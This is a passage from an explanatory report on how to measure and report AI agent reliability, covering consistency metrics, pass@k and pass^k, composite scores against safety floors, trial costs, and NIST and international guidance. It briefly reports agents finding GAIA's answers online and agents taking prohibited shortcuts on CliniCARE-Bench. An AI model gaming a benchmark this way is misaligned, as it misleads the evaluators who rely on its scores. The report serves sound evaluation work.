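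An agent that fails nearly every task is bound to look consistent, so more caution is needed with Rabanser and colleagues' finding that small models are often at least as consistent as large ones. At 16.7% accuracy, outcome consistency cannot be lower than 0.44, while at 50% it can be as low as zero. The least accurate agent in the tracker scored 0.80 for consistency, and one with 50.3% accuracy scored 0.55. Rabanser and colleagues suggest a different explanation, that large models know more ways to approach a task.

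Rabanser and colleagues used one scaffold per benchmark and acknowledge that other scaffolds could give different results. They also warn that temperature 0 may make agents look more reliable than they would be at the temperatures that give the best accuracy.

Princeton University describes three changes since the first version of the study:

- The team added GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. All were clearly more accurate than earlier models, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors.
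- It corrected the outcome-consistency formula, which had given zero to every task with mixed results.
- It closed three routes by which agents could find GAIA's answers, including copies of the benchmark online.

### Reporting several success metrics

The simplest proposal is to publish mean success, pass@k and pass^k together. In Li and colleagues' results for the Thinkingbox benchmark, GPT-5.2 has a mean success of 46.3% (95% interval 43.1% to 49.4%), a pass@20 of 84.8% and a pass^20 of 11.8%. It solved 44 of the 507 tasks in every trial and 77 in none. These counts, unlike the pass^20 figure, do not depend on the choice of estimator.

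Reporting only the gap between pass@k and pass^k would be a mistake, because an agent that never succeeds has a gap of zero. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of analytical tasks, reports this gap and marks smaller values as better. On one group of 48 tasks, an agent built on GLM-5.3-Flash had a pass@3 of 54% and a pass^3 of 31%, a gap of 23 points. On another group of 18 tasks, the same agent never succeeded, so its gap was zero.

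A fuller report gives the number of successes on every task. Readers can then compute pass@k and pass^k for any k up to the number of trials, draw a coverage curve, and compare agents task by task. They can also adjust the results to their own mix of work. Milletarì and Kundu give an example in which an agent succeeds 20% of the time on one task and 80% on another. Mean success is 35% if the first task makes up three-quarters of the work, and 65% if the second does.

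The evaluator already has these counts, so publishing them requires no more trials. But few people will read a table with 500 rows. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues sort tasks into three groups: solved every time, sometimes and never. This is much easier to read, but the groups depend on the number of trials. A task that the agent solves with probability 0.9 has a 73% chance of being classed as solved every time with three trials, but only a 12% chance with twenty.

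Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, propose reporting accuracy alongside the *intraclass correlation coefficient* (ICC), which psychologists and medical researchers use to judge whether repeated measurements agree:

ICC = variance between tasks / (variance between tasks + variance between trials of the same task)

Their example is two agents with 73% accuracy, one with an ICC of 0.66 and the other with 0.30. If every result is a success or a failure, these numbers imply that the first agent has a pass^2 of 66% and a pass@2 of 80%, while the second has 59% and 87%. The first is more consistent, and the second gains more from a retry.

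The ICC alone is a poor guide to reliability. An agent that succeeds 95% of the time on every task has an ICC of zero, because its success rate does not vary between tasks. Mustahsan and colleagues acknowledge that a low value can mean either an inconsistent agent or tasks of similar difficulty.

They also advise developers to trust an accuracy gain only if the ICC rises too, but developers who followed this advice would reject some clear improvements. Suppose an agent always solves half of its tasks and never solves the others, and an update lets it solve each of the others 50% of the time. Mean success rises from 50% to 75% and the agent gets no worse on any task, but its ICC falls from 1 to 0.33.

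### One composite score or separate minimums

People often want a single number because they have to choose one agent. A single score also makes it easy to follow progress over time. If the evaluator fixes the formula in advance, a developer cannot pick whichever of twelve metrics looks best.

The formula for an overall score determines which strengths can offset which weaknesses. The top two agents in the Princeton University tracker have overall scores of 0.87 and 0.86. The second agent is more accurate (79.0% against 74.6%), more consistent (0.84 against 0.82) and slightly more robust (0.95 against 0.94). It ranks lower only because its predictability is lower (0.80 against 0.84). A company that doesn't use an agent's stated confidence should prefer the second agent.

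Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score because an average can hide rare disasters. Their separate safety score has a milder form of the same problem. It multiplies the chance of a violation by the average severity of violations and subtracts the result from 1, with weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 for low, medium and high severity. An agent that commits a high-severity violation in 1% of tasks therefore scores 0.99, the same as one that commits a low-severity violation in 4% of tasks. Publishing the number of violations at each severity level would distinguish the two agents.

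Another approach is to keep the results separate and set a minimum for each. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a profile for each agent a bank uses, a document it describes as "not a scalar score". The profile states how independently the agent works, where it operates, which actions it may take and which controls contain it. It also lists pass-or-fail conditions, called floors. An agent that fails a safety floor gets no profile, however high its average performance. Each profile applies to one installation of the agent, and a new model or tool can void it.

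Floors, or minimum required scores, suit risks that good average performance should not offset. But someone still has to choose them, and strict floors take many trials to verify. To show with 95% confidence that an agent issues wrong refunds in fewer than one in 1,000 cases, an airline would need about 3,000 trials without an error.

The floors should also depend on whether someone checks the agent's work before it takes effect. Rabanser and colleagues note that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant if someone reviews its output. The same agent could be unacceptable if its actions take effect immediately.

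### The cost of repeated runs

The strongest practical argument for simple reporting is the number of runs that more detailed reporting requires. In Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the same team says an earlier version of its study took over 500 benchmark runs for 14 models. The study used two benchmarks, so each model ran each benchmark about 18 times.

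When the total number of attempts is fixed, running more trials per task means testing fewer tasks. Mustahsan and colleagues calculate that, for a typical mix of variation between tasks and between attempts at the same task, the standard error of the mean success rate is 68% lower with 400 attempts spread over 100 tasks than with 400 spread over 10. But measuring consistency as well requires at least two attempts per task.

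Evaluators can run somewhat fewer trials by treating tasks differently. Hariri and colleagues suggest monitoring the Bayesian interval and adding trials only when it is too wide. Evaluators can also focus robustness and safety tests on the tasks where a failure would be most serious, as long as they disclose this in the report.

### What official guidance and developers report

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft of voluntary practices for benchmark evaluations in January 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* says the draft covers both language models and agents, and invited comments until the end of March. According to Princeton University researchers, the draft lists the number of trials per item as a setting that balances cost against uncertainty. They asked for repeated trials to be a basic requirement, because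 repeated trials also measure consistency, and for reports to include how much results vary between runs of each task.

In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of governments that includes the US and the UK, published more detailed advice in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. It tells evaluators to run several trials per item and document how many. Because pass@k, majority voting and averaging measure different things, evaluators should also state which one they used and why it fits their aim. The guidance suggests mean accuracy for typical performance and worst-case statistics for assessing risk. It sets no minimum number of trials and does not cover agent evaluations, for which it refers readers to Rabanser and colleagues, among others.

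Government evaluations report some of these details. In its test of DeepSeek V4, NIST named the agent scaffold and gave the token budgets: 500,000 weighted tokens for SWE-bench Verified and 1 million for two other benchmarks. It used the developer's recommended sampling settings. After a joint agent-testing exercise, UK AISI and its partners concluded that evaluators should examine what an agent did during a task as well as whether it passed.

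*CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) supports that conclusion. The 16 agents tested on audits of hospital records had accuracies from 65.3% to 76.1%. When an answer counted only if the agent had also avoided prohibited shortcuts, the scores fell by 4.8 to 14.8 points and the ranking changed.

Developers commonly report averages over several trials. In Anthropic's June 2026 report on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, most coding scores are averages over five trials at maximum effort (Digital Applied, 2026). The scores for competing models come from their developers' reports, so the test conditions may differ. On Terminal-Bench, 20.9% of Fable 5's trials triggered a safety refusal and switched to an older model partway through. The score therefore measures the combination of two models that a customer would use.

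*Section 6*, a page of notes on Anthropic's earlier report on Claude Mythos Preview, shows how much test conditions can affect a score. The model averaged 82% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 over 89 tasks with five attempts each. With corrected tasks and a four-hour time limit, it scored 92.1%. Anthropic could also calculate pass@5 and pass^5 from the 445 trials behind the first score, without running the model again.
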